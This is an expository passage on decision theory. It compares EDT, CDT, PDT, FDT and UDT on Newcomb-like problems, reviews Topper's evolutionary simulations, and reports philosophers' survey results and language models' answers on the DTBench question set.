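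Sjölander defines EDT and CDT as maximising averages over the population, and adds *personal decision theory* (PDT), which maximises the payoff an agent expects for itself. Suppose smoking would make 60 per cent of people better off and the rest worse off by the same amount. Everyone would smoke if they all followed CDT, including the 40 per cent it harms, whereas only the people who benefit would smoke if they all followed PDT.

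Sjölander proves that PDT scores at least as well as any other theory, and CDT at least as well as EDT, assuming that the beliefs each theory relies on are correct and that a theory affects payoffs only through the acts it recommends. The result about PDT is less impressive than it sounds, because a PDT agent with correct beliefs knows exactly what payoff each act would bring. Sjölander suspects that some authors already understand CDT in this personal sense.

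Newcomb's problem can violate the second assumption, because the predictor may respond to the theory as well as to facts such as the agent's age. CDT and PDT two-box, and EDT one-boxes if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which the predictor would be more likely to expect two-boxing if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. If the transparent box holds x and a full opaque box holds z, CDT scores higher than EDT when

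Δ < x/z

With the usual prizes, this means a Δ below 0.001. Lewis's condition for EDT to favour one-boxing uses the same threshold, but applies it to how much more often one-boxers than two-boxers find a full box. Suppose the predictor uses only age and birthplace, and these are good guides to what people choose. One-boxers then find the million far more often, so EDT recommends one-boxing. But teaching everyone EDT would not change anyone's age or birthplace, so Δ is zero and EDT scores $1,000 less than CDT. If the predictor instead reads brain activity that fully reveals which theory a person follows, Δ is 1 and EDT scores $999,000 more than CDT.

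An agent whose theory allows randomising can sometimes earn more than one that always one-boxes or always two-boxes. In the version with boxes worth 5 and 10, suppose the predictor predicts two-boxing with probability p² when the agent two-boxes with probability p. The agent's average payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p²), which is highest at p = 0.25. The agent then earns 10.625 on average, compared with 10 for always one-boxing and 5 for always two-boxing.

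This contradicts authors on both sides who say without qualification that CDT, or EDT, is right about Newcomb's problem. It also differs from MacDermott and colleagues' account, in which the agent itself can choose by intervening on its policy. In Sjölander's model, only an outsider sets the theory. He does not analyse FDT, but it ties with EDT under his assumption that the predictor treats two theories alike if they recommend the same act to everyone.

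A two-boxer can accept all of these figures. An official can use the score to decide which theory to teach before the predictor makes its forecast. Causalists treat the choice made after the forecast as a separate question.

### Fair comparisons of payoffs

The notation for policies makes Yudkowsky and Soares's idea of a fair problem more precise. A problem is *fair between theories* if any two agents with the same policy π have the same expected payoff V(π), whatever reasoning led them to that policy. Payoffs then depend only on what an agent does or would do. In transparent Newcomb, for example, the payoff depends on what the agent would do if it saw a full box, even if it never sees one. Demski's fairness conditions for learning agents are similar, but they also cover exploratory acts.

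The definition rules out a predictor that predicts CDT agents less accurately than it predicts other two-boxers, a possibility that Sjölander raises and sets aside. It also requires the problem to assign a payoff to every policy, which some versions of transparent Newcomb don't do. If the predictor forecasts only whether the agent will one-box, an agent can make every forecast wrong by one-boxing only when the large box is empty. MacDermott and colleagues avoid such contradictions with a general rule that predictions must depend on the agent's policy and not on the action it takes.

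Even among fair problems, the result depends on when the comparison starts. If it starts before the prediction and scores each agent by V(π), no agent scores higher than UDT as long as UDT's initial probabilities are correct, because UDT chooses the policy with the highest V(π). If it starts after the contents of the boxes are fixed, as in the causalists' comparison by opportunities, two-boxers always finish $1,000 ahead of one-boxers with the same opportunities. Both comparisons evaluate agents only by what they do, so fairness is no reason to prefer one over the other.

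In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated a population of FDT and CDT agents playing games over many generations. After each generation, about 1 per cent of agents reproduced, with higher earners more likely to do so, and about 1 per cent died, with lower earners more likely to die. A further 0.1 per cent changed type at random. Topper left out EDT because of its problems and its unpopularity.

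The first game was a prisoner's dilemma that gave each player 7 for mutual cooperation and 4 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. The population began with equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, who represented CDT agents. Each player received a signal that identified its opponent's type correctly 90 per cent of the time. FDT agents cooperated when the signal identified the opponent as FDT and otherwise defected. In the first generation, their expected payoff was 6.8 a round, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and FDT agents came to dominate the population. When the signal was right 60 per cent of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents.

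The second game was transparent Newcomb with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor that was 99 per cent accurate. FDT agents averaged 9,910 a round and CDT agents 1,100, so FDT took over quickly. Topper then drew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, and FDT quickly dominated in three of six runs.

In the third game, players tried to guess two thirds of the average guess. The population settled at about 78 per cent FDT and 22 per cent CDT. But this result comes from how Topper programmed the CDT agents, which ignored one another when they estimated the average. In the first round, with equal numbers of FDT, CDT and random guessers, CDT guessed 23.68 and FDT guessed 21.05, which was exactly right. CDT allows an agent to have beliefs about what other CDT agents will guess. If the CDT agents had taken one another into account, both types would have guessed 20, which would have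 been right. Topper acknowledges that the treatment of CDT here is rather shallow.

All three games reward agents for taking account of predictors or of players who reason as they do. Other choices would have produced other winners:

- In ordinary Newcomb's problem, EDT agents would have one-boxed and done as well as FDT agents. The transparent version makes them two-box.
- If each round of transparent Newcomb had begun with two full boxes, CDT agents would have earned 11,000 and FDT agents 10,000.
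- If the game had been counterfactual mugging, and each round had begun after the coin landed tails, agents who refuse would have gained $100 a round on those who pay.
- If the game had been XOR blackmail, and only agents who received a letter had competed, the agents who pay would have won.

The prisoner's dilemma may not even be fair by the definition above, because the signal reveals an opponent's type, not what it would do. Opponents could defect against a program that behaved exactly like FDT under another label, even where they would cooperate with an FDT agent. The transparent Newcomb game avoids this flaw because its predictor forecasts the action. Its result is sound, but like the model by Albert and Heiner, it shows only that selection favours one-boxers when they exist before the prediction, which causalists do not dispute.

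### What philosophers and language models choose

Philosophers remain divided. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39.0 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes and 31.2 per cent towards taking one. Most of the rest chose neither.

In 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors released a dataset of questions for language models about Newcomb-like problems. Epoch AI describes the current version, DTBench, as 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers. Kundu and colleagues reproduce one in which Alice is about to face transparent Newcomb and must decide whether to buy and wear a sleep mask. The other 130 questions ask about attitudes, such as whether an agent should cooperate with an exact copy of itself that cannot see its move.

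According to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5 answers 98 per cent of the capability questions correctly, where random guessing would score 40 per cent. Current models can therefore work out what follows in these problems, and the more interesting question is which theory they prefer.

Anthropic now tests its models on decision theory before releasing them, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has a section on this. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the card for an earlier model, describes a nearly linear trend in which Claude models that did better on the capability questions had attitudes that matched EDT more often. Better reasoning might explain the trend, but so could other causes, since these models come from one company and probably share much of their training.

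The attitude questions also separate EDT from FDT poorly. A member of the dataset team explains in the discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the two theories agree on almost all of them. The exceptions include a few questions like Parfit's hitchhiker, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging. The dataset has very few questions like the smoking lesion, because defenders of EDT deny that EDT recommends abstaining from smoking in realistic versions. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.7 said that it did not endorse EDT, which led some readers to suspect that the trend was really towards FDT.

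The individual answers give this suspicion little support. Excluding questions that also measured something else, Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT on 17 questions. On 13 of these, the team member thought that FDT gives the same answer as EDT, so the model departed from both. In one of the 13, a disguised smoking lesion, it chose the equivalent of not smoking, although FDT and EDT with the tickle defence both recommend smoking. Only two of the 17 were questions on which EDT differs from both its updateless version and FDT. The team tentatively plans to add more questions of this kind so that the test can measure updatelessness separately.
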